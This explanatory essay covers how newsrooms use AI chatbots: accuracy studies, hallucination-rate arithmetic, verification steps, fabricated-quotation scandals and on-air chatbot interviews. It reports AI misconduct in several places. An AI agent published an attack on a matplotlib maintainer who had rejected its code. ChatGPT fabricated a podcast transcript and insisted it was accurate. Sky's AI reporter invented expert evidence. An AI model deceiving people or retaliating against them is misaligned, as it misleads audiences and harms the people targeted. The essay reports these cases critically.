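Full Fact ran the test that comes closest to a producer's position during breaking news. From February 2026 its reporters drafted a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their own article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. Grok mistook footage of a fire near Glasgow Central station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel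 Aviv, and its answer looked researched because it included the name of an Israeli outlet, a date in October 2024 and a street.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. Both companies that responded objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used ChatGPT through a developers' interface, which differs from the consumer product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the same claims were "consistently debunked" when it put them to the Gemini website.

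Google's first point has some merit. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models, made seven of the 33 errors that Full Fact lists from before it published its articles, fewer than either older model. Google's retest is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when the fact checks were already online and the chatbots could draw on them. A chatbot answering a newsroom's question on the day would have had no fact check to find.

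Everyday questions gave better results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive civic topics. Most of the errors were out-of-date facts given as current, or rules from one part of the United Kingdom applied to all of it. BBC journalists had found an error of the second kind in 2024, when ChatGPT and Perplexity described a rise in the energy price cap as UK-wide although it did not apply in Northern Ireland.

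NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports the most favourable result. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, to write two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of search results. The summaries that search engines place above their results did worse.

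Three-quarters is a good score on questions designed to mislead, but roughly 45 of the 180 answers were still muddled or wrong. For one of them, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Such a late caution is a danger particular to broadcasting, where a presenter with twenty seconds to fill would have stopped reading long before it.

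Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) gave a much worse figure. Forum AI, a firm that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections. That figure can include small slips that the European broadcasters would not have rated as significant, so it doesn't show that chatbots have become worse since 2025.

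### Why a 59 per cent guessing rate is not an error rate

Another set of 2026 figures is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives them hard questions in fields such as law, health and business and allows them to decline. From the results it calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

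The rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model guesses instead of holding back when it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) lists a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4 per cent, shared by two Gemini 4 models.

A reporter who wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong 59 per cent of the time would be making a serious mistake, because that figure is its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among only the questions it didn't answer correctly. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the same test, answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly. Its net score, which is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, is 67, so it is wrong on about 12 per cent of all questions. But those wrong answers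 make up 12 of the 21 per cent it doesn't answer correctly, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent.

A low rate can also mislead, by making a model look more useful than it is. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 per cent. If a model like that knew the answer to only one question in ten, it would be wrong on about 7 per cent of the questions, so it would seldom mislead a presenter. But it would be of little use, because it would leave more than 80 per cent of the questions without a full answer.

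These figures don't carry over directly to news, because the questions are difficult by design and test what a model can recall, while a chatbot asked about today's events will usually search the web. An editor can still use the rate to judge how much it means that a chatbot answered at all. A confident answer is some evidence that a model has the information if the model rarely guesses, but much weaker evidence if it guesses on most of what it doesn't know.

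### Did the broadcasters have an interest in the result?

The BBC and the EBU's members compete with chatbots for audiences. In their October 2025 report, they urge regulators to act and ask for more control over how AI companies use publishers' work. Their journalists rated the chatbots' answers, partly on how the chatbots had treated the journalists' own organisations.

The design had weaknesses too. Each question included an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible", which few members of the public would type. One such instruction seems to have contributed to an error. It steered Perplexity towards a Georgian broadcaster's site that had no coverage of Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute, and Perplexity answered that, according to the site, Musk had not made one. Some ratings were also strict. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT had described a French politician as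 lacking "experience" where the source suggested a lack of "preparation".

So the 45 per cent may be somewhat high even for 2025. But strict marking doesn't explain the wrong Popes and dead links, which anyone can check in the published examples. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's work on generative AI, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy but perhaps not as much as it found. Archer is an interested party, so NPR's conduct is better evidence. NPR was one of the 22 broadcasters in the 2025 study and had the same competitive interest as the others, yet a year later it published a test in which chatbots did better than search engines. NPR also reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who have no newsroom to defend, found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

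### What an error rate means for a programme

Suppose a presenter reads out five chatbot answers in one programme, and each has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious error, the broadcasters' figure for accuracy errors. The chance that all five are free of serious errors is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so the programme has about a 67 per cent chance of broadcasting at least one serious error. If newer models have brought the error rate down to 5 per cent, that chance is about 23 per cent. The chance rises with each further answer, and a programme that reads out five a week will have read out twenty within a month.

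| Answers read out | If 20% contain an error | If 5% do | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 18% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Errors in five answers about the same earthquake are not, because the chatbot may draw all five from the same outdated page. Errors then cluster, so more programmes contain none and the affected ones contain several.

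The table also shows how much checking alone can reduce errors. A producer who catches three out of every four errors before broadcast cuts a 20 per cent error rate to 5 per cent.

### Checking an answer before it goes out

The Associated Press tells its journalists to treat chatbot output as unvetted source material, and the usual methods for handling such material work here, as one answer from the broadcasters' study shows. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a 2025 Copilot reply to the Canadian broadcaster CBC stating that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined.

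The producer first splits the answer into claims that could be true or false separately. This answer has two, the number of members and the position of Sweden. Navarro's sentence about Wilson had three: that a man called Hunter deButts existed, that he was Wilson's brother-in-law, and that Wilson pardoned him. Lopatto could reject the family relationship but could not prove that no such pardon took place, and took care to separate the two. The Decoder first reported Lopatto as saying that deButts had never existed, and had to correct it.

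Small words need checking as carefully as names and numbers. ChatGPT's answer to the BBC on bird flu gave "only seven cases" for the UK and Europe, when seven was the figure for the UK alone. Perplexity's answer to Czech Radio described surrogacy as prohibited by Czech law, which neither prohibits nor permits it. A producer who checked only the number seven, or only whether the Czech Republic had legalised surrogacy, would have missed the errors.

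Next, the producer opens the page that the chatbot cites, which may not exist or may be about something else. ChatGPT gave CBC a link to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor the policy exists. When Radio France asked about Musk's salute, Gemini credited a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The programme was satire, which a producer would have discovered by briefly listening to it.

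Copilot's link on NATO would have passed this step. It led to a genuine CBC article that matched the answer, but the article was from 2023 and Sweden joined NATO in 2024. A producer who stopped at the citation would have broadcast a false statement sourced to a reputable broadcaster. An article's date matters as much as its contents. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006.

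The producer then needs a source that does not depend on the chatbot or the page it cited. For the number of NATO members, the obvious choice is the alliance's own list, which gives 32. Five websites that copied one agency story amount to one source, so it helps to ask where each source got its information and whether it would still carry the claim if the first source had never existed. In the *Le Point* case, a search would have turned up several websites repeating the story about Ukrainian soldiers, all of which led back to a fake video in the magazine's name. The magazine's archive or a call to its editors would have settled the question.

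This step may not produce a confirmed answer. During an earthquake, a chatbot will probably give a number even if officials are still counting, but the presenter can tell viewers that the count is not finished.

The last step is to stop using the chatbot as a source. The line in the script becomes "NATO has 32 members", on NATO's authority, and the producer can show an editor the evidence. A claim with no other support does not go on air. The story does not need to mention the chatbot, just as a reporter who finds a court record through a search engine does not credit the search engine, because the audience needs to know what the claim rests on, and that is the record.

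Even if the producer must do all of this, a chatbot can save some time in finding where to look, though it can't shorten the reading. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that he now prefers to start with chatbots when looking for new sources outside his own field. In some cases the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the chatbot found it. A reporter who has the Turkish article translated and reads it has a source that a search in English might have missed.

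Facts for a live programme have to be checked before it airs. Producers often know the day before what the guests will discuss, so they can prepare definitions, figures or a list of past pardons from sources, and the presenter does not need to ask a chatbot on air.

### Why a second chatbot is not a second source

In newsrooms that ask for two sources, a second chatbot's agreement does not satisfy the rule, because the sources are supposed to have learned the information separately. Chatbots can repeat claims from the same bad web page, as three AI products did with the BBC journalist's planted blog post, and their developers train them on much of the same public text.

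Full Fact's list includes 33 errors from before publication. In 13 of them, two or more models gave the same false answer, and in 12 of those 13 the models came from different companies. Two Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok all accepted as genuine an AI-generated picture of the Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission, so a producer who consulted all four would not have learned that it was fake.

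The list leaves out the questions that every model got right, so it can't be used to measure how strongly the errors are linked. The stronger the link, the more often an answer that two chatbots agree on is wrong. Suppose that each gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 64 cases out of 100 and both are wrong in four, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. Now suppose that whenever one is wrong, the other makes the same mistake half the time. Both are then right in 70 cases and wrong in 10, so an answer they agree on is wrong 12.5 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, that figure is 20 per cent, and the producer learns nothing from their agreement.

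The producer cannot know which of these situations applies to the question. The link is likely to be strongest when one false story dominates the search results. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, as is usual in the first hours after an event.

Asking the same chatbot again doesn't verify its answer either, but it can turn up better leads. Caulfield recommends telling it to look at and summarise the evidence and sources, and finds that the second answer is usually better.

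## Chatbot wording published as a person's quotation

A chatbot's wording becomes a false quotation when a news organisation puts it in quotation marks and attributes it to a real person who never said it. On radio and television, a caption or a presenter's "in his words" can serve the same purpose as quotation marks. A false quotation can get past an editor who would catch a false fact, because it often fits the person's known views. A politician may well despise defectors, and an engineer may well worry about AI agents, but those views are little evidence that either of them used the quoted words.

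### How a summary acquires quotation marks

Reporters usually ask the chatbot what someone has said about a subject, or for the exact sentences in a document that bear on it. Both requests tend to produce quotations. Models learn partly from news articles, where a quotation mark usually appears next to a name and the word "said", so they produce one too. They generate the words inside quotation marks the same way they generate other text, so the quotation may not match the source.

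If the original is in the text the model is working from, the most probable next words are often the speaker's own, so the quotation may be exact. It may also lose a clause or gain a stronger verb, because the altered sentence was nearly as probable. If the program couldn't open the original, the model makes up a sentence from the prompt and from the way such people generally talk. The reporter sees a neat quotation in each case. In the BBC's 2024 test, 13 per cent of the chatbots' quotations from its articles were wrong.

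The reporter then puts the chatbot's reply in the same notes as lines typed during a phone call or copied by hand from a speech. An hour later, nothing in the notes shows which quoted words were the speaker's. The editor who reads the draft sees a named person, an occasion and a quotation in the right style.

### Poilievre's "turncoats"

The *New York Times* article of 14 April 2026 reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney had secured a majority in Canada's parliament, helped by Conservatives who had switched to his Liberals. According to *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026), the article quoted Pierre Poilievre as saying in a March speech that "turncoats" with "any shred of integrity left" should "resign their seats tonight" and stand in by-elections the next day. The corrected article instead quotes an April speech, in which Poilievre said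 that when members switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out".

The invented line is ruder than the real one and makes a different proposal. It calls on the defectors to leave voluntarily, whereas Poilievre wanted to give voters a way to remove them. Readers would have misunderstood the Conservative leader's position.

A *Times* spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool, which the paper would not identify, returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations from it. Stevis-Gridneff could therefore have checked the quotation against the video.

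On 15 April a reader named Iris, who had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and not found the remark, replied to Stevis-Gridneff's post on the social network Bluesky. The correction came on 1 May, and the spokesperson said it was delayed because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. Pixel Envy notes that by then the quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7.

Willison (2026) quotes another sentence from the note, in which the paper states that Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats "in that speech". The qualification is sensible because a newspaper can check one speech but can hardly check everything a party leader has ever said. It is therefore much easier to publish an invented remark than to prove that nobody made it.

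### Shambaugh's blog

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself. The agent's account then published an attack on him. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the episode on 13 February with quotations that it attributed to Shambaugh's blog.

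Shambaugh had written none of the quotations Ars Technica attributed to him. One described agents that "generate personalized narratives". Another was about communities "built on trust and volunteer effort"; 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* looked for it in his blog and did not find it. Shambaugh notes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica had not contacted him and that his blog blocks AI programs from reading it. He guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and generated plausible sentences instead.

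Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the article's two writers, gave a different account. Edwards said he was working from bed with a fever and tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, that was meant to "extract relevant verbatim source material" for an outline. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words".

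Both accounts may be partly right, since a blocked page could explain why the first tool failed. But if Edwards gave ChatGPT the text of the blog, the model produced false quotations even with Shambaugh's real sentences available, which would mean that pasting in a document does not guarantee accurate quotations. Either way, Edwards wanted exact extracts, as a careful reporter should, and knew more than most reporters about how chatbots fail.

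Ars Technica took the article down the same day and apologised to Shambaugh two days later. Edwards took full responsibility and cleared his co-writer, Kyle Orland, who a few weeks earlier had criticised other outlets for reporting that Grok had apologised. By the end of the month Edwards no longer worked at Ars Technica.

### Vandermeersch's newsletter

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC, ran the Irish business of the publisher Mediahuis before it made him a fellow to explore the responsible use of AI in newsrooms. In early 2026 Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, looked into one of his posts about *Journalism 2050*, a project of the *Columbia Journalism Review* and a research centre at Columbia University. The post quoted eight people, but van den Bos could not find the quotations in the project or anywhere else. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026),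 by one of the people misquoted, reports that his investigation found such quotations in 15 of 53 posts on Vandermeersch's Substack newsletter. NRC exposed the case. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, describes the 53 as articles written for Mediahuis.

Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries. The OECD's *Senior Journalist Suspended for Publishing AI-Generated Fake Quotes* (2026), a database entry whose text is labelled as AI-generated, lists ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google notebook tool, and records that the articles were later removed. The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI* quotes him as having relied on the summaries, "trusting they were accurate". His method took him further from the speakers' words than that of Edwards,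 who had wanted exact quotations. Summaries normally reword their sources, so a quotation taken from one is unreliable even when the summary is good.

### Berlingske's experts

In May 2026 the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* published an article, based on a report by the country's Economic Council, on whether it makes more economic sense to protect drinking water by treating it or by banning pesticide spraying. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) describes how a journalist at the rival paper *Information* tried to trace the three experts quoted in the article. *Information* could not find Lars Mogensen, supposedly a professor in Aarhus, or Anne Kjær Nielsen, supposedly a professor at the Technical University of Denmark. Hans Estrup Andersen did exist, but he was at a different university from the one given and had not spoken to *Berlingske*.

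The article also misquoted the council's report. In translation, the published sentence read that treatment "must become very cheap" before it would be preferable to a ban on economic grounds. The original has the same words, but with "despite uncertainty in both estimates" in the middle. By omitting that phrase, *Berlingske* presented a hedged finding as a firm one. This is the hardest of these errors to notice because nearly all of the quotation is genuine.

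*Berlingske*'s editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said the reporter had used an internal AI tool against the paper's guidelines, Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) reports in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*. The paper corrected the article, suspended the reporter and hired an outside consultant to check the reporter's other articles since the new year. The consultant found small errors in four of them, none connected with AI, and the reporter returned to work in late June.

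No editor at the four newsrooms caught the quotations before publication. A reader, the misquoted person, a freelancer and a rival reporter found them, each by looking for the original.

### The direct-contact rule

Ars Technica already had a rule in February that allowed AI-generated material only if it was clearly labeled and used as a demonstration. The rule did not help, because Edwards thought he was quoting Shambaugh and did not realize he was publishing AI-generated material.

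The rule the site wrote afterwards requires anything a reporter attributes to a named source to come from the reporter's own contact with the interview, transcript or document. Even a tired reporter who doesn't know where a sentence came from can apply the rule by asking whether they have heard or read it in the original. If they can't remember, they have to check the original.

The rule's wording has one gap, which is that it covers only a "named source". An invented remark by "a senior official" is more dangerous than one by Lars Mogensen, because people outside the newsroom can't search for a name and discover that the official doesn't exist. A newsroom that adopts the rule should also apply it to anonymous sources.

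Broadcasters have an advantage here, because playing a clip of a politician speaking meets the rule. A producer who looked for a clip of the "turncoats" line would have discovered the problem. Broadcasters lose this advantage when a presenter reads the words out or a graphic displays them.

### Testing the rule on harder examples

The rule allows a reporter to quote from a machine transcript of a recorded interview after listening to the passage, because the reporter has then heard the interview itself. Cyca says journalists normally use the software to find the part they want and then transcribe it by hand. The *Times* spokesperson described the Poilievre line as a summary "incorrectly rendered as a transcript", so a reporter who trusted anything that looked like a transcript could follow the rule and still publish an invented quotation. A transcript should count only if a known person or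 institution stands behind it, as with a parliamentary record, or if the reporter has compared it with the recording. Cyca treats speech recognition as a different kind of technology from generative AI. That distinction is useful but no longer clear-cut, since some newer transcription programs also generate text token by token and can fill a silence with words that nobody spoke.

**Machine translation.** Suppose a reporter who can't read Danish uses a chatbot to translate the Economic Council's sentence into English for a quotation. If the translation drops "despite uncertainty in both estimates", it will still read smoothly, and the reporter won't be able to spot the omission even with the original open. The rule should therefore not allow the quotation until someone who reads both languages has compared the two versions, and the newsroom should tell its audience that the words are a translation.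 This is stricter than the rule's literal wording and will be inconvenient for small newsrooms covering foreign news, but they can still use the machine translation to decide whether a passage is worth sending to a translator.

The rule allows a quotation found through a chatbot if the reporter then finds the words in the original. The reporter has to check the whole sentence, because a search for only the second half of *Berlingske*'s altered quotation would have found a match in the council's report. The reporter has to check the speaker and the date too, since the *Times* also had the wrong month.

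Even an accurate quotation can misrepresent the speaker, because the chatbot selected the remark and the speaker may have said something more representative a minute later. Reading or watching the surrounding passage removes most of this risk, though a reporter who asked for "the strongest attack" on an opponent should expect an unusual one.

The rule does not allow a reporter to remove the quotation marks from an AI summary's wording and publish it as a paraphrase, because it covers everything that a reporter attributes to a source. Vandermeersch said that he should have paraphrased, which may seem more cautious, but the Poilievre case supports applying the rule to paraphrases too. A paraphrase saying that Poilievre wanted defectors to resign that night would have misreported the speech just as badly as the quotation did. It would also have been harder to catch, because Iris would have had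 no exact phrase to look for.

One example is the OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), an entry about Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, Rosenbaum has acknowledged the errors. He may well have, but a reporter would need to find his statement before attributing the acknowledgement to him, and could use the summary only as a lead.

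### Are false quotations anything new?

Journalists invented quotations long before chatbots existed. Cyca recalls Stephen Glass, who fabricated stories at *The New Republic* in the late 1990s, and Jayson Blair, who left the *Times* in 2003 after inventing details in his reporting. Honest reporters also mishear people and tidy up their words. If newsrooms survived all that with ordinary checking, one can fairly ask why chatbots need their own rule.

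To some extent, newsrooms don't need a separate rule for AI. A general requirement that reporters have heard or read what they quote would have caught Glass too. Some recent scandals are also old kinds of fraud carried out with better tools. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists freelance writers with false or doubtful identities who sold articles to well-known outlets. One of them, Victoria Goldiee, claimed to have interviewed a doctor who denied having spoken to her.

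The growth in numbers is harder to judge, because lists like Tobitt's contain only the cases that someone caught, and people are now looking for them. The recorded cases do come from many kinds of newsroom. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1265*, the Norwegian news agency NTB withdrew a story about a telecoms company's security report. The story reportedly contained five fabricated quotations and a "security director" who did not exist. The OECD's *AI-Generated Content Causes Misinformation and Media Scandal in Germany* (2026) describes a German opinion article produced with Google's Gemini.

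If 13 per cent of a chatbot's quotations are wrong, a writer who uses three in each post without checking them will publish at least one bad quotation in about 34 per cent of posts (1 − 0.87³). Vandermeersch's 15 out of 53 is 28 per cent. The comparison is loose, since nobody has published how many quotations he took from chatbots, but it suggests that a writer could end up with a record like his without using an unusually bad chatbot.

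Invented quotations are also more convincing than most human errors. A misheard remark often sounds slightly odd, and the speaker can usually recall the occasion. The CJR writer spent many minutes searching for where she might have said something about "immersive knowledge", and Google's AI Overviews sent her to a speech by somebody else. An editor has little chance of recognising a fake quotation by ear if even the supposed speaker has to look it up.

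The biggest change is that reporters can now publish invented quotations without knowing it. Glass and Blair knew they were inventing, while Edwards and Vandermeersch say they believed that what they published was based on real words. This weakens a usual defence against fabrication, asking reporters for their notes. A fabricator may have none to show, but Edwards could have produced notes containing the quotations. An editor now has to ask for the recording or the source page, open at the passage.

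## Interviewing a chatbot on air

When a presenter interviews a chatbot, viewers hear the answers directly, so they know a reporter didn't invent them. But they can't tell why the program produced those answers, and the interview format makes this harder to judge. Viewers are used to guests who know something, hold opinions and face the consequences of what they say.

Broadcasters tried on-air conversations with machines before the technology was good at them. In April 2017 China's state news agency, Xinhua, broadcast a live conversation between Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, and Jia Jia, a robot in the form of a young woman that Xinhua billed as a special reporter. Quartz's *A robot reporter was grilled by a leading AI expert* called the exchange "super awkward". Today's chatbots can hold a conversation for several minutes, so viewers get fewer reminders that they are watching a machine.

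### What is the audience meant to learn, and about whom?

A demonstration, an interview and an impersonation can look the same on screen because in each one a presenter asks questions and a chatbot replies. An editor can tell them apart by asking what the audience is meant to learn and about whom.

In a demonstration, the presenter questions a chatbot to show the audience how it behaves, and a false reply can be as useful as a true one. In an interview, the audience learns what a guest knows, thinks or feels, so a programme that interviews a chatbot invites viewers to treat its replies as testimony. In an impersonation, the chatbot uses a real person's name, face or voice, and the audience learns, or believes it learns, about that person.

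The same question can belong to different formats. A presenter might ask a chatbot for the capital of Australia to see whether it gets the answer right, or because the presenter doesn't know. An editor can usually tell which from what happens next, because in a demonstration the presenter tells the audience the correct answer. A segment can also change format from one question to the next, so an editor has to judge each exchange separately.

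### Demonstrations that worked

In June 2025 Sam Coates, deputy political editor of Sky News, showed viewers how ChatGPT had generated a fake transcript of a podcast he presents. Members of the gaming forum EN World discussed an incident that matches his in a thread titled *ChatGPT lies then gaslights reporter with fake transcript*. According to its opening post, ChatGPT produced the transcript before anyone had uploaded the episode. When the reporter challenged it, the program still answered that he had uploaded it and that the transcript was accurate.

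This item easily passes the test. Viewers were learning about ChatGPT, and Coates could tell them what was true because he knew what he had uploaded and what he had said on the podcast. One forum member thought a journalist who covers AI should have expected ChatGPT to make something up, but another replied that the surprising part was the repeated insistence. That insistence makes the item useful to a general audience, since many people would try to check a doubtful answer by asking the chatbot whether it was sure.

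Sky had run a more elaborate test two years earlier. With a Norwegian coder, Kris Fagerlie, it built an AI reporter from ChatGPT and other public software to see whether it could do a journalist's job. According to Advanced Television's *Sky News tests AI reporter* (2023), the program pitched a topical, accurate and impartial story idea within a single 20-minute run, but it also fabricated expert evidence for the piece. Sky published both results, and either one alone would have misled viewers.

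A reporter can also demonstrate a chatbot through personal experience. The NPR journalist Windsor Johnston (2025) went on a "date" with a chatbot called Javier and reported that it listened and never interrupted, but could not feel the breeze off the water. The psychologist Lori Gottlieb then explained on air why such company might come to feel empty. Johnston described the experience and Gottlieb supplied the expertise, so the report did not need the chatbot's opinion of AI dating.

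These items show that a program can do something, which takes only one example. They don't show how often it does it.

### Tilly Norwood on NBC

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated character that its makers present as an actress. Particle6, the production company of the Dutch comedian and technologist Eline Van der Velden, developed it through an AI talent studio called Xicoia, according to *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood* (Smith, 2025). On 14 September 2026, NBC's *3rd Hour of Today* showed Chloe Melas's video call with the character, which appeared in a room with lightbulbs and a plastic flamingo.

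*'How Bizarre Is This?' NBC News Airs Interview with AI-Generated Actress* (Austin, 2026) quotes much of the conversation. Melas asked why Norwood had decided to do interviews, and the reply compared the character to "a new kind of paintbrush". When asked how it felt about the hostile reaction to its debut a year earlier, it answered that this had "stung a bit". Asked which actress it most resembled, it said it had no wish to be like a human actor, then said a viewer might mistake it for Scarlett Johansson.

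Melas also asked about AI's dangers. Experts had recently issued warnings, and a former Anthropic employee had claimed that people in the field knew the technology could realistically wipe out humanity within a decade. The chatbot called this "a very serious concern" and added, "My purpose is to be a creative tool, not a threat."

By this test, these are interview questions, because viewers were supposed to learn how Norwood felt, whom it resembled and what it thought of the danger. The answer about danger is the weakest evidence, since a character built for entertainment would probably reassure viewers whether or not the warnings were right. A researcher who had issued one of those warnings could have explained and defended it. Abu-Fadel adds that it is unclear from Mediaite's account of the interview whether the reply was prepared in advance.

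Abu-Fadel recalls that in 2024 Scarlett Johansson objected to an OpenAI voice that she thought sounded like hers, after she had declined to license her own. OpenAI denied modelling the voice on her and paused its use. A reporter who wants to know whether Norwood's appearance draws on Johansson's has to ask Particle6, because a chatbot's claims about its maker prove little.

At the end of the segment, Melas told viewers that the voice was robotic and that the character was "glitchy" and repeated itself. She had hung up and called back a few times, and the program forgot that they had spoken, but it could comment on her appearance and surroundings. This demonstration was the most informative part of the segment. Melas had varied the conditions, noted what changed and reported it in her own words.

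### Piers Morgan, Tom Conti and a switch to Chinese

Four days later, on 18 September, the character appeared on *Piers Morgan Uncensored* to promote a film called *Misaligned*. AV Club's *Tilly Norwood glitches out on Piers Morgan Uncensored* (2026) reports that the Scottish actor Tom Conti, a fellow guest, asked whether the other actors in the film were real. After a long silence, Conti repeated the question. The character then described a "hybrid production" in which real writers, directors and editors were still very much involved, and added that the aim was not to replace anyone.

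Conti remarked that Norwood hadn't understood the question. Norwood then replied that the other actors were "all digital twins, just like me", and began to explain "hybrid production" again before switching to Chinese mid-sentence. When Morgan asked why, it replied, "Sometimes my wires get a bit crossed."

Most of the coverage was about the Chinese, but the answers to Conti's question were more interesting. The first reply listed the humans who worked on the film and left out actors. The answer that the cast was digital came only after Conti objected that Norwood didn't understand the question. Even then the answer was unclear, because "digital twin" usually means a copy of a particular person, and Norwood is supposed to be an invented character. If the other performers are copies of real actors, a reporter would want to ask Particle6 whether those actors agreed and what they were paid, and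 could check the answer with them.

The explanations of the glitch were no better. Van der Velden told the trade publication Deadline that Norwood "can be a bit of a show-off" and that she was "guessing" it wanted to show off its language skills. *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Starts Speaking Cantonese Mid-Interview* (Alston, 2026) ran this under a headline saying the creator had called the switch intentional, although she was only guessing. Neither "crossed wires" nor "showing off" identifies a fault. A language model can slip into another language when one unlikely word makes more words in that language likely, but nobody outside Particle6 has the records that would show whether that happened here.

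### The Anchorage Press interviews Walter

The website Alaska News publishes about 20 very local stories a day, on subjects such as Juneau's summer sales tax and a man ticketed for killing a bull moose out of season. An AI agent called Walter, after the American newsreader Walter Cronkite, writes much of the site. Schlosser (2026), in *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska*, reports that the twin brothers and technology entrepreneurs Lee and Lucas Brown are behind it and aim to replace the traditional newsroom with AI.

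In September 2026 Nathaniel Herz, executive editor of the *Anchorage Press*, a local weekly, asked to interview Walter. The two communicated through a chat window, according to *This Alaska journalist interviewed an AI 'news reporter'* (Grove, 2026). A chat window suits a demonstration better than a video call because it gives the paper a complete written record of the questions and replies, which it can publish in full.

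Walter is a legitimate subject for such a demonstration, since Alaskans already read its work. But questions about how it checks its stories are questions about the Browns' system, which Walter may describe incorrectly. Its thousands of published articles are better evidence. A reporter could compare fifty of them with the court records, police notices or council minutes behind them. Herz also runs a competing news outlet, so he has a stake in the answer and a good reason to publish the whole exchange.

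Radio listeners heard the story from a person. Alaska's public radio covered Herz's interview, and in October *Behind the screens* (2026), from the national programme Marketplace, had Herz describe what happened. A presenter can ask Herz which replies surprised him and what he later found was untrue, and can expect him to remember.

### Giving a program a real person's voice

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 other people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. On 4 August 2025, which would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday, the former CNN anchor Jim Acosta published an interview with an animated avatar of him. Joaquin's parents, Manuel and Patricia Oliver, who campaign for tighter gun laws, had created the avatar and invited Acosta to talk to it. When Acosta asked what had happened to Joaquin, the avatar replied that gun violence had taken him too soon.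 Asked for solutions, it recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement. Manuel Oliver told Acosta that he knew this was AI and was not trying to bring his son back.

OFF Radio Kraków, a channel of the public broadcaster in Kraków, Poland, relaunched in October 2024 with AI-generated presenters after parting with its journalists. One presenter interviewed a synthetic version of the poet Wisława Szymborska, who won the Nobel Prize in 1996 and died in 2012, about the 2024 prize, which had just gone to the South Korean novelist Han Kang. The head of Szymborska's foundation had agreed to the use of her name. After a public outcry, the station ended the planned three-month experiment within about a week.

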